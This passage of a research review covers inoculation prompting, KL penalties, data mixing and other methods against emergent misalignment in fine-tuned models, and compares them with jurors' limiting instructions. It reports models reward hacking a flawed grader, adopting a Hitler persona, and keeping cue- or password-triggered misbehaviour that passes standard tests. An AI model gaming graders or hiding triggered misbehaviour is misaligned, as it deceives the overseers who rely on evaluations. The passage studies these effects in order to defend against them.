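| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| 5% random ordinary data | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected ordinary data | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty and steering lost between a third and a half of the narrow lesson. Mixing in selected data lost none of it, making it the best method here and an exception to the usual trade-off, though it left more incoherent answers than steering. Each figure comes from a single training run. The inoculation prompt did better on a larger model, with 32 billion weights.

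The KL penalty can also prevent a model from learning harmless things. Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra problems that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic signs. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30 and 38 per cent, but with the penalty it stayed at zero or 1 per cent. The penalty did no harm on reading questions in Faroese, a language the model initially handled poorly. This may be because the algebra problems required answers that contradicted the original model's arithmetic, whereas a Faroese answer can be copied from the passage.

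The success of data mixing is surprising, because Soligo, Turner and colleagues had found that adding good advice on other subjects never produced a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. Ordinary chat may work better because it resembles the test's general questions, but that resemblance would also make the test too easy. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed almost no misalignment on the usual questions when only 10 per cent of their training data was ordinary chat and the rest was insecure code, but the misalignment returned when prompts resembled the code examples.

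The kind of data also matters. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the unpopular tastes Woodruff had collected, mixed with the model's own answers to questions about itself. This reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary data or using an inoculation prompt, and combining it with the inoculation prompt worked best. They made this comparison on only one model and one dataset, and the largest mixture increased the number of training examples by half.

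*Inoculation Adapters* (June 2026) reports the broadest comparison, testing the adapters against inoculation prompting, preventative steering, concept ablation and a KL penalty in nine experiments on five model families. Each training set combined a wanted trait, such as answering in French, with an unwanted one, such as dangerous advice about extreme sports. The model was supposed to apply the wanted trait to other subjects.

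On average, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or steering. A version that learns when to weaken the adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed the unwanted one better. Another version also weakens the task adapter wherever the inoculation adapter is strong. It kept about as much of the wanted trait as training with no defence, but suppressed the unwanted one only about as well as steering. Concept ablation and the KL penalty did worse than these methods on average.

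The confidence intervals are wide and results vary a lot between experiments, so the researchers say they can't draw firm conclusions beyond their nine cases. The averages may slightly understate how well the adapters work, because the researchers used the first adapter they trained in each case but picked the best of several versions of some rival methods. The KL penalty was at a disadvantage because it discourages every change in general behaviour. That suits a developer who wants a lesson to stay narrow, but here the wanted trait had to generalise.

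The adapters had their clearest advantage on traits that a prompt can't easily elicit. Three of the experiments tested such traits: a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech it refused to write, and sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in these experiments, while steering worked in two and the adapters did well in all three.

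### Reinforcement learning and larger models

A constraint that works on written examples can fail in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for solving mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent. When they added an evil persona vector during training, accuracy stayed at 66 per cent at a strength of 1 and fell to 38 per cent at a strength of 5. The vector probably made the model write fewer correct answers, leaving less for training to reward. Inoculation prompting and mixing in ordinary data did not reduce the final accuracy, while a KL penalty lowered it by three points.

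Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found a way to make the KL penalty less costly. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which a model could fool by writing its own empty test. Training used a system prompt about being a programmer, but they applied the penalty only to the model's answers with no system prompt. They reasoned that a model's default character influences its behaviour under every prompt, so holding that character steady should prevent cheating in general and leave the model free to improve at programming. Averaged over four test prompts, the results were:

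| Training | Correct solutions | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| No constraint | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompt | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| KL penalty with no system prompt | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

The new penalty almost eliminated cheating and kept the whole gain in accuracy. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because the gain was under five points and accuracy varied by several points between runs. The test also puts inoculation prompting at a disadvantage, because that method permits cheating and mainly aims to stop it from leading to worse behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* cites a 75 to 90 per cent reduction in such behaviour in Anthropic's production training.

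Results with larger models have been mixed so far. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 120 billion weights on documents describing a special mode, marked by an invented word, in which AIs may misbehave. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with that word in the system prompt, and tested it without the word. Misalignment on other subjects was 17 per cent, against 41 per cent for a model that had the same system prompt but had not been trained on the documents. The model still learned harmless styles from the same data, such as writing in German. But ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well, and training on the documents did not reliably help models of 30 billion and 550 billion weights.

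Zhao and colleagues' penalty had a different effect when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on written examples of cheating. The model's cheating fell from 69.5 to 10.7 per cent under prompts not used in training, but rose slightly, from 69.0 to 74.2 per cent, under the training prompt.

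## Is the forbidden behaviour removed or only made conditional?

A fine-tuned model that behaves well on a standard test may have lost the forbidden tendency, or it may show it only when a prompt contains some cue from its training. Dubiński and colleagues call the second possibility conditional misalignment. They found it after inoculation prompting, after mixing ordinary data into the bad examples, and after further training on good examples.

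Telling the two apart requires a comparison model that never saw the bad examples, such as the model before fine-tuning. Let *r*(*x*) be how often the fine-tuned model misbehaves under a prompt *x*, and *r*₀(*x*) how often the comparison model does. If the behaviour has gone, then

*r*(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) for every prompt *x*

If the behaviour is conditional, the two rates match on ordinary prompts, but *r* is higher on prompts that contain the cue. The comparison matters because most models will be rude when asked to be, so a rude answer to such a request is not evidence of anything left over from training.

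Testers look for prompts on which the rates differ, since one clear difference is enough to prove that something remains. They change the system prompt, paraphrase the instruction used in training, or move their questions closer to the training subject. They can also retrain the model briefly, since a behaviour that has gone should be about as hard to teach as it was the first time, or search the model's activations for signs of the behaviour that don't appear in its answers.

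### What brings the behaviour back

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models they had trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The models showed no emergent misalignment without a system prompt, or with one about being helpful, honest and harmless. System prompts similar to the inoculation prompt easily brought it back, which is not very surprising, since they call for malice. But a system prompt stating only that the model writes insecure code also brought some of it back, and so did one stating that it writes secure code.

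Models trained on requests for insecure code for teaching purposes behaved similarly. A system prompt that mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class drew misaligned answers from them a small fraction of the time, but not from the original model. Dubiński and colleagues measured this more fully by putting the usual questions inside a classroom request. GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers rose from almost zero to 7.1 per cent, while GPT-4o's reached only 0.3 per cent.

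They also found that harmless prompts, such as instructions to be direct and honest or to seek the truth, could revive misalignment in models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code, so the misalignment must have come from the inoculated training.

The results were more extreme with the 90 facts that together fitted Adolf Hitler. Inoculated models gave their name as Hitler nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was present, compared with 31 per cent of the time for models trained without inoculation. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought back the Hitler persona too, even though it is the opposite of the inoculation prompt. A developer who added such an instruction as a second safeguard could therefore trigger the behaviour it was meant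 to prevent.

How often the trait came back varied a lot between training runs. Under one loosely related prompt, some runs never produced the persona and others produced it 90 per cent of the time. In runs with a different inoculation prompt, only close imitations of that prompt brought the trait back. The wording of the inoculation prompt evidently affects how many other prompts bring the trait back, but two examples are too few to suggest a rule for choosing that wording.

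Data mixing, which performed well in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, can also leave misaligned behaviour that a similar cue triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20 per cent that were for fish contained poison, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

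Their models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat had also done well on the usual questions. With a system prompt asking for answers in a code-like format, the rates of misaligned answers were:

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Reducing the share of bad examples from 90 to 20 per cent made little difference to GPT-4o's behaviour when the cue was present. This makes sense if the model learned to be malicious only in code-like settings, which fits both the bad and the ordinary examples, whereas general malice does not. The ordinary data therefore pushes the model towards the narrow solution, much as the KL penalty did for bad medical advice, but the condition it learns may depend on an answer's format instead of its subject.

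Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41 per cent of the time with the code-like cue. That was still about ten times the rate without the cue, and many of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. They did this to get closer to reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer produced any misalignment. The exact inoculation prompt still produced it 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when the training answers came from Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

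### Would any cue do?

Riché and Warncke objected that removing a fixed training prompt can suppress a trait whatever the prompt says. This happened to a wanted trait in one of their paraphrasing experiments, where they trained a model to answer in French and in capital letters, with an inoculation prompt against the capitals. Using a single fixed prompt almost eliminated the French as well. As they increased the number of paraphrases used in training, the French returned while the capitals stayed rare. So the fixed prompt had suppressed a trait it didn't mention, but the protection against capitals did not depend on the prompt's exact wording. They got the same pattern with poetic writing as the wanted trait and scepticism as the unwanted one.

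The unwanted trait returned in most of their other experiments. This fits their objection but doesn't clearly establish it, because varying the prompt might also weaken genuine inoculation, for example by making the model slower to learn the link between the prompt and the trait.

The best reply is that irrelevant cues usually protect far less than relevant ones. Tan and colleagues found this with their placebo prompt, and Grant and colleagues found it with random facts. O'Brien and colleagues also trained one control model on risky advice under the same system prompts as the main model, but never trained it on the documents that gave the invented word its meaning. When tested without those prompts, this control was no less misaligned than a model trained with no system prompt.

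Conditioning on arbitrary text is therefore part of the effect in some experiments, but it can't be all of it. However, the reply does not show that inoculation removes anything. Riché and Warncke suspect that even successful inoculation works by conditioning that ties the unwanted trait to the prompt more tightly than the wanted one. Tan and colleagues also suggest that inoculated models may learn to show the trait only when a trigger is present. Both groups would then expect some cue to still bring out the trait, and they disagree mainly about how selectively the prompt works.

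### Teaching the model where the cue ends

Ordinary inoculation puts the same prompt on every training example. Dymkiewicz and colleagues argue that the data therefore never show the model that the wanted trait should continue without the prompt, or that the unwanted one should stop. Their stratified method adds a small set of clean examples, which show only the wanted trait, to provide this contrast.

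They paired the clean examples with four kinds of system prompt: neutral ones, irrelevant statements such as a fact about snow leopards, instructions with the opposite meaning to the inoculation prompt, and direct orders not to follow it. The last two kinds paired good answers with wording that might otherwise become a cue for the unwanted trait. Leaving out either of these two increased the trait by 1.5 to 2 points on a 100-point scale, while leaving out either of the others had effects too small to be sure of.

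Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured leakage, which is how strongly the unwanted trait appears when the prompt does not request it. They scored the trait from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores across six kinds of prompt. Some of these prompts resembled the inoculation prompt in structure, shared its keywords or negated it. For comparison, they trained models on clean examples alone, with twenty times as many different examples.

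| Unwanted trait | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Stratified inoculation came close to the clean-only models on sycophancy and sports advice, but was far worse on financial advice. It also reduced emergent misalignment more than ordinary inoculation did, from 28.5 to 12.6 per cent after financial advice, from 11.0 to 2.1 per cent after sports advice and from 29.3 to 10.6 per cent after medical advice.

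The financial figures should be treated with caution. They count only coherent answers, and fewer than 40 per cent of the stratified models' answers were coherent. The model trained only on prudent financial advice also gave harmful answers 17.4 per cent of the time, up from 3.3 per cent before training. Something other than harmful advice must have contributed to that increase, perhaps the dense jargon that all these models were learning.

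The original cue still works after stratified training. When the inoculation prompt asked for capitals, the model scored 90.6 out of 100 for using them. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two ways to restrict access to the trait. Pairing some clean answers with the inoculation prompt itself weakened the trigger roughly in proportion to the number of clean answers. They also tied the trait to a password. With the right password, misalignment in the three harmful-advice cases was between 50 and 77 per cent, and with a wrong, altered or missing one it was at most 16 per cent. A company could strip the password from users' messages, but the password is a stronger trigger than the inoculation prompt, which produced rates of 26 to 67 per cent after the same training without passwords.

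They also repeated one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments to see whether stratified training would reduce the misalignment that harmless prompts bring back. Ordinary inoculation left almost no misalignment to reduce, with 5 misaligned answers out of 742, compared with 6 out of 731 for stratified inoculation.

### A cue that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tied the unwanted trait to a token that no typed text can produce. A model represents each token in its vocabulary by a row of numbers, and their method adds new rows for one invented token:

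1. Collect about a thousand pairs of answers to the same requests, one with the unwanted trait and one without.
2. Keep the model's weights fixed and train only the new token's rows, using questions such as which of two answers shows more of what the token names.
3. Fine-tune the model with the token as the whole system prompt on the bad examples, and with varied ordinary prompts on clean ones.
4. Delete the token's rows before anyone uses the model.

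The tests used versions of Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B trained on bad advice about sports, finance and medicine, or on unpopular tastes. In the cases that allowed a fair comparison, models trained with stratified inoculation gave misaligned answers 12 to 32 per cent of the time when given the English inoculation prompt, compared with at most 8 per cent for models trained with the new method. For Qwen trained on sports advice, the rate fell from 32 to 0.1 per cent. Without the prompt, the trait appeared about equally often under both methods, so the new method mainly blocks deliberate attempts to revive it.

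Africa and Holmes tried 21 other typed prompts, including translations and descriptions of the trait. In the models trained on sports and finance, none raised the answers' danger score more than 0.02 above the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. But some prompts brought out the trait in the models trained on medical advice and unpopular tastes.

Using an unfamiliar token does not by itself stop ordinary text from reviving the trait. Training normally starts with the token set to the embedding of the word "thing", and a control experiment left that embedding unchanged. Typing "thing" then revived the trait in Qwen and Gemma almost as strongly as the token itself did. To see why the trained token was safer, the researchers compared the activations it produced with those from about 1,040 typed prompts. On sports and finance, none of the typed prompts produced activations close to the token's.

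However, the trait returned when Africa and Holmes put the token's rows back, and the model strongly preferred reckless answers to safe ones. They describe the method as hiding the behaviour rather than deleting it. O'Brien and colleagues' invented word, which their model learned from documents before fine-tuning, had been easier to get around, because prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning increased misalignment even without the word.

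The method has other limits. OLMo lost part of the wanted trait, adding historical background to 15 to 49 per cent of its answers, compared with about 50 per cent after stratified inoculation. The method also failed on sycophancy and harassment. Without a cue, Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers 27.4 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent after stratified inoculation, and hiding the cue can't help with a trait that appears without one. An automated search with access to the weights found prompts that revived the unwanted trait almost as much in Gemma as after stratified inoculation with the same clean data, and about half as much in OLMo, but the search failed on Qwen.

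For comparison, Africa and Holmes tested GRAFT, a method that aims to delete the forbidden behaviour. It sends the updates from harmful examples into a separate set of weights, which the developer then discards. GRAFT leaked less in 11 of 12 combinations of task and model. But it also removed most of the wanted trait from Gemma, which after the sports training gave historical background in only 13 per cent of answers, compared with 89 per cent for the token method. On OLMo, GRAFT preserved more of that trait than the token method did.

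### What machine unlearning suggests

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines success as behaving like a model retrained from scratch without the data, which is the blinded baseline applied to a whole model. Existing methods often miss this standard, because fine-tuning an unlearned model on separate, harmless data tends to bring the forgotten content back. A model that never had the content should have nothing to recover.

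*Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a direct test on Llama 3.2 3B. The model unlearned a set of facts and then retrained on a small portion of them. Its answers to questions about the rest showed that it had recovered much of that knowledge. The retraining data did not contain those facts, so the simplest explanation is that the model had kept them. Even harmless retraining recovered the target knowledge in most of the unlearned models.

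A survey, *SoK* (2025), likewise concludes that current methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. In one study it covers, adding optimised endings to prompts recovered 54 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. The survey also warns that some attacks are too powerful to show whether a model has kept knowledge, because an attacker who can feed it arbitrary numbers in place of words can make it produce facts it never learned. Running the same attack on a comparison model would expose this problem.

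These studies concern facts, and a general tendency such as malice may behave differently. But they show that a model can pass prompt-based tests and still quickly recover the facts when retrained. The newer inoculation methods have not been tested against retraining. Dymkiewicz and colleagues have not checked whether the boundary their method teaches survives later reinforcement learning, and Africa and Holmes tested only prompt-based attacks.

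### When conditional suppression is good enough

Sometimes the developer wants the behaviour to be conditional. The bank that trains its model on fraudulent letters, for example, would not want the ability removed. Africa and Holmes similarly argue that a developer may want to keep knowledge of cyberattacks available to trusted users. The condition then has to match the permitted use, and a model that becomes deceitful whenever someone mentions banking would not meet that requirement.

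If nobody wants the behaviour at all, its overall rate depends on how often the cue appears. Let *t* be the share of requests that contain the cue, *c* the rate of misbehaviour with it, and *u* the rate without it:

overall rate = *t* × *c* + (1 − *t*) × *u*

GPT-4o's rate of forbidden behaviour with the code-like cue was 22.3 per cent when a fifth of its training data was insecure code. If one request in a thousand contained that cue, it would add about 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate, which a company might accept for a chatbot that answers questions about train times. In a programming assistant, half the requests might contain the cue, which would add about 11 percentage points.

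Such averages are not very reassuring if users look for the trigger. A company that runs the model on its own computers can block a password, withhold a token and watch for repeated attempts, but once it releases the weights, anyone can retrain them. A trigger also matters less if the original model would already do the forbidden thing when asked. Gemma already wrote code that cheated on its tests 96.9 per cent of the time when a prompt requested it, so a leftover trigger for that behaviour gives a user almost nothing new.

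Dubiński and colleagues think these methods may still be worth using, because they often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and reduce it on prompts with cues. But in their Hitler experiment, a prompt with a cue made things worse: the inoculation prompt brought out the persona far more often than it had appeared without inoculation. They also stress that a clean result on standard questions can give false confidence. Developers can test for likely cues by writing prompts that imitate the format and subjects of the bad examples. This is much harder when the bad examples got into the training data by accident, because developers may not know what to imitate.

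## How do people and trained models differ, and what follows?

A juror who hears a limiting instruction has to understand it, accept it, and follow it while weighing the rest of the evidence. Fine-tuning includes none of these steps. An instruction in the training data matters only through its effect on the model's predictions, which is why asking for a trait during training can protect against it, even though a judge could not protect a defendant by telling jurors to assume the worst of him. A model that reads an instruction in a prompt is closer to the juror, because it processes the instruction together with the forbidden information when it answers.

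| | Juror | Prompted model | Model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an instruction takes effect | The juror understands it and tries to obey | The model responds as earlier training has taught it to | It changes how likely the training answers are |
| Effect of requesting the forbidden behaviour | Encourages it | Encourages it | Can protect against it |
| What remains without the instruction | Memories of the evidence and the instruction | Nothing, in a new conversation | Changed weights, often with a link between the instruction and the behaviour |
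| Nearest blinded baseline | Other people who never heard the evidence | The same model in a new conversation | The model before training, or one trained without the bad examples |

Training can also tie a behaviour to words largely regardless of their meaning. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with an invented word for a mode in which AIs may misbehave. The model often misbehaved even when a later prompt negated the training instruction, though this varied a lot between training runs. A juror who understood the word would also have understood the negation. The model had still probably learned something about the word's meaning, since prompts about a quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation raised its misalignment on other subjects from 17 per cent to between 27 and 37 per cent.

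Prompted models may have the same trouble as people who are told not to think of a white bear. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) deals with models that write out reasoning for an answer they have already been given. Telling such a model to suppress the answer may make the answer more prominent, because the model has to keep avoiding words that would reveal it. This hypothesis is untested, but it makes predictions that Wegner could not have checked in his students. Compared with a model under a neutral prompt, the instructed model should attend more to the answer, and a simple classifier should detect the answer more easily in the model's activations.

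### What only models allow

A jury decides a case only once, but an experimenter can run a model on the same case 2,000 times with the forbidden fact and 2,000 times without it. If the decisions are near an even split, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a ten-point bias would be obvious. Wistrich and colleagues had far fewer decisions to compare in their car search case and would probably have missed a bias of that size. However, repeated runs of one model don't show how other models would decide.

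An exact copy of a model that has not seen the fact can also make the decision, as in Christian and Mazor's experiments. A developer can return to weights saved before the model saw the bad examples and train again without them. A court can order a new trial with new jurors, but it can't return the first jurors to the state they were in before they heard the evidence. The developer has to know which examples to leave out, though, and retraining can be expensive.

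Researchers can also examine a model's internal states for signs that a suppressed behaviour might return. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) covers two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5 model. Prompts brought a behaviour back more strongly when they produced internal states similar to those produced by the inoculated training context. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or a standard measure of similarity of meaning. Testers could therefore use it to decide which prompts to try first. The result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the internal state causes the behaviour to return.

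### What people have

A juror can follow a rule because she agrees with the reason for it, and can apply that reason to situations the judge never mentioned. Giving a model a reason has less predictable effects. Claude 2.0 treated groups more equally when a prompt explained that discrimination was illegal, while Gemma treated them less equally.

Jurors also have to defend their views to each other, and may object if one of them relies on forbidden evidence. Twelve copies of one model would be a poor substitute, because a bias in the weights affects every copy. Different models might catch more of each other's mistakes, but they have often learned from much of the same text and may share the same biases.

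Reasoning models narrow part of the gap because they write before answering, which lets them recall the instruction, identify conclusions that depend on forbidden information, and revise them. This may explain why they did better at tracing the consequences of a knowledge cutoff. They still aren't accountable as a juror is, since the written reasoning can leave out whatever influenced the decision. Reasoning can also be directed at the wrong goal, as when it led Gemini 3 Pro to continue a pattern of wrong answers.

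### Judging someone who acted under orders

The closest human parallel to inoculation prompting is judging someone who acted under orders. When a teacher assigns a student an essay defending a policy, we learn little from the essay about the student's own beliefs, because the assignment also helps explain what she wrote. The psychologist Harold Kelley called this the discounting principle: the role of a given cause "is discounted if other causes are also present" (quoted in Pirok, 1983, *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle*).

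Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, found that people follow this principle only partway. In two experiments, students at Duke University read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimated the writer's true opinion. Some learned that the writer had chosen a side, and others that an instructor or a debating adviser had assigned it. In a third experiment, students heard a recorded speech for or against racial segregation, by a speaker who had supposedly received a list of ready-made arguments. The table gives the gap between the opinions that students attributed to people on opposite sides, and the share of that gap that disappeared when someone else had assigned the side:

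| Experiment | Gap when the person chose | Gap when someone assigned the side | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam answer | 42.2 | 21.2 | 50% |
| Castro, debate speech | 34.8 | 17.6 | 49% |
| Segregation, northern speaker | 52.4 | 29.8 | 43% |
| Segregation, southern speaker | 51.9 | 25.3 | 51% |

Knowing about the assignment removed only about half of the gap, whereas complete discounting would have removed all of it. The students had noticed the assignment. In the second experiment, those who read an assigned essay in favour of Castro rated the writer's freedom at only 2.08 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some students first had to write an essay on an assigned side themselves, but this made no clear difference to their estimates.

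One explanation is that people first infer a character trait and then correct for the situation, and that the correction takes effort. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) describes a 1988 experiment in which people watched a silent video of a nervous woman. Subtitles showed that she was discussing either something embarrassing, such as her sexual fantasies, or something ordinary, such as her hobbies. Viewers made allowances for the embarrassing topics when they had nothing else to do, but not when they had to memorise the list of topics, even though the list was the information they needed.

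Discounting only half of the essay's effect may also be reasonable. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, points out that an assigned essay tells us nothing about its writer only under two conditions. The adviser must have assigned the sides without regard to anyone's opinion, and the order must have been equally compelling for supporters and opponents. Otherwise, a strong defence of Castro is still some evidence that the writer supports him. If *a* is the writer's opinion, *d* the position demanded, and *s* the strength of the order from 0 to 1, Jennings assumes that

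expected position of the essay = *a*(1 − *s*) + *ds*

When *s* is 0, the essay depends only on the writer's opinion. When *s* is 1, it depends only on the order, and a reader should fall back on how common each opinion is. In between, a reader should combine the two:

probability of opinion *a*, given the essay ∝ how common *a* is × probability of the essay, given *a*, *d* and *s*

With *s* at 0.6, this model reproduced the general pattern of Jones and Harris's first experiment. With *s* at 0.75, it closely matched new answers from 127 students. Jennings chose the value of *s* to fit those answers, so the match shows only that readers may have reasoned consistently from their own assumptions, which can still lead to wrong conclusions. In other studies, people read essays that real participants had written under orders, and their estimates of the writers' opinions were closer to the essays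 than to the opinions the writers had stated.

### Is explaining away the same process?

This account of evidence fits much of what happens in inoculation prompting. *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute*, a post about using AI models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, favours the view that each training example is evidence about what kind of assistant would give that answer in that context. On this view, a request for insecure code works like the teacher's order. If a helpful assistant would refuse the request, then the request does little to explain the flawed code, which still suggests a bad character. This would help explain why prompts that a model refuses to follow often protect it poorly.

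Disobedience also has similar effects on people's judgments and on training. Some of Jones and Harris's students read a balanced essay by someone with orders to take a side. On average, they rated the writer's support for Castro at 40.5 when the orders were to attack him and 33.0 when the orders were to defend him. Praise for Castro revealed more about the writer's views when it went against orders. Likewise, training on flawed answers has to change a model more when those answers break a prohibition.

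But the same pattern can come from different processes. The best evidence for a difference comes from *Inoculation Adapters*, in which an adapter protects the model even though it contains no description of the task and no excuse for the bad answers. The adapter also lowers the loss at the start of training, as the explaining-away arithmetic predicts. People can allow for an order only if they know about it, whereas in training it is enough to make the bad answer more likely.

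The effect of irrelevant prompts is hard to explain as discounting. In one of Riché and Warncke's experiments with bad medical advice, a training prompt that told the model it was a chess player partly prevented the broader misalignment, even though being a chess player doesn't excuse dangerous medical advice. Discounting and inoculation also have different results. A reader who discounts an assigned essay forms one opinion of the writer, while an inoculated model can behave well under most prompts and badly under prompts that resemble the training instruction.

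Shaklee and Fischhoff's account of human discounting comes closer to what happens in training. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (1977), they proposed that people look for causes until they have enough to explain an event, then ignore or dismiss the others. Similarly, once the prompt makes the answer likely, training has little left to change. But participants in their experiments discounted less when they were more motivated and when the experimenters confronted them with their own discounting. Ordinary fine-tuning has no step in which the model reconsiders whether it stopped too soon.

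People and trained models are therefore alike mainly in outcome. People discount what they read by thinking about the writer's situation. Training has a similar effect because there is less error to correct, though the content of the prompt still matters. The adapter and chess-player experiments both used written examples. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model can interpret its instructions before writing the answer that training rewards, so its understanding of the situation might matter more.

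### Keeping the information out

When a court doubts that jurors can follow an instruction, it can exclude the evidence, remove part of it, or hold separate trials. Separate trials are one solution to the problem in *Bruton*, where one defendant's confession implicated another. Developers can similarly filter the training data, redact prompts, or use a separate model. These methods don't depend on the model ignoring anything, provided they keep out all the relevant information.

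Redaction works best when the forbidden information is easy to separate from the rest of the prompt. Even then, it can leave clues, such as a gendered pronoun or a name that suggests an applicant's race. In *Gray v. Maryland* (1998), the Supreme Court similarly held that replacing a defendant's name in a confession with a blank or the word "deleted" did not solve the *Bruton* problem, because jurors could easily guess whose name was removed. Redacting a prompt also can't remove what a model learned in training.

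A separate model is useful when a developer needs a behaviour for only one purpose. The bank could fine-tune one copy on fraudulent letters for staff training and leave its customer service model unchanged. *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* illustrates the risk of using one model for everything with a small experiment. After fine-tuning on 3,000 examples that strongly undermined privacy, a model with 6.9 billion weights gave misaligned answers 11.25 per cent of the time, up from 0.25 per cent. A milder privacy dataset and one about rash autonomous action caused no increase. The examples contained incorrect answers or bad practices, so the experiment is weak evidence about training a model to carry out surveillance competently.

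Separation can also fail if the developer later trains the main model on the other model's output, because such training can transfer even a preference for owls.

### How far can filtering go?

Filtering training data has an advantage over unlearning because a model can't recover what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Tan and colleagues cite, reported that filtering the text used in a model's initial training builds "tamper-resistant safeguards" into models with downloadable weights.

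However, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* suggests that choosing better text for initial training may not protect the model during later fine-tuning. A developer may therefore have to filter the fine-tuning data too.

That becomes difficult when good and bad traits appear in the same examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues give the example of helpful French answers written entirely in capital letters. A developer who wants only the French can't delete the capitalised answers without deleting all the French too. In their main experiments, 5 per cent of the examples were clean, so even a perfect filter would have discarded 95 per cent of the data. Repeating the clean examples did not reliably strengthen the wanted trait, but adding more varied ones did.

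Rewriting the answers can sometimes solve this problem. Changing capitals to lower case is easy, and a language model could translate the answers if French were the unwanted trait. Correcting bad medical advice is harder, because someone has to know the right advice and check every answer.

Filters also misclassify examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that, with stratified inoculation, mistaking clean examples for bad ones did far less harm than mistaking bad ones for clean, even though it affected three times as many examples at the same error rate. Mistaking clean examples for bad ones does more harm if the developer deletes suspicious examples, because those clean examples are lost. Keeping uncertain examples under an inoculation prompt avoids some of that loss.

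Removing most of the bad examples may not be enough, because GPT-4o still misbehaved in response to a code-like cue when only a fifth of its training data was insecure code. Some datasets, such as the 90 facts that together matched Adolf Hitler, contain no obviously bad examples, so a filter would have to detect what the examples had in common.

### Objections to the jury analogy

The comparison with jurors can lead developers to expect too much from prohibitions in training. Fine-tuning is more like practice. A pianist who practises a passage with the wrong fingering gets better at that fingering, even if her teacher has written "don't play it like this" at the top of the page.

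Courts and developers also forbid things for different reasons. Many rules of evidence protect something other than accuracy, such as the privacy of a conversation with a lawyer. A juror may ignore such a rule because it seems to prevent a correct verdict. A developer who forbids general deceit usually objects to the deceit itself. Research on whether jurors resent a rule therefore has little bearing on whether training will make a model deceitful.

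Another difference is that a jury decides one case and then disbands, while a company may use the same model in millions of conversations. Every copy of the model has the same weights, without the differences in experience that can lead jurors to disagree. An error that would affect one trial could affect every user whose prompt contains the same cue.

The analogy with jurors works better for prompted models. Experimenters can compare both jurors and models with a blinded baseline, and both seem to do better when they have something to replace the forbidden belief. But similar failures may have different causes. For example, knowing how attention heads let irrelevant text affect a model's answer doesn't explain why a juror finds it hard to set aside a defendant's criminal record.
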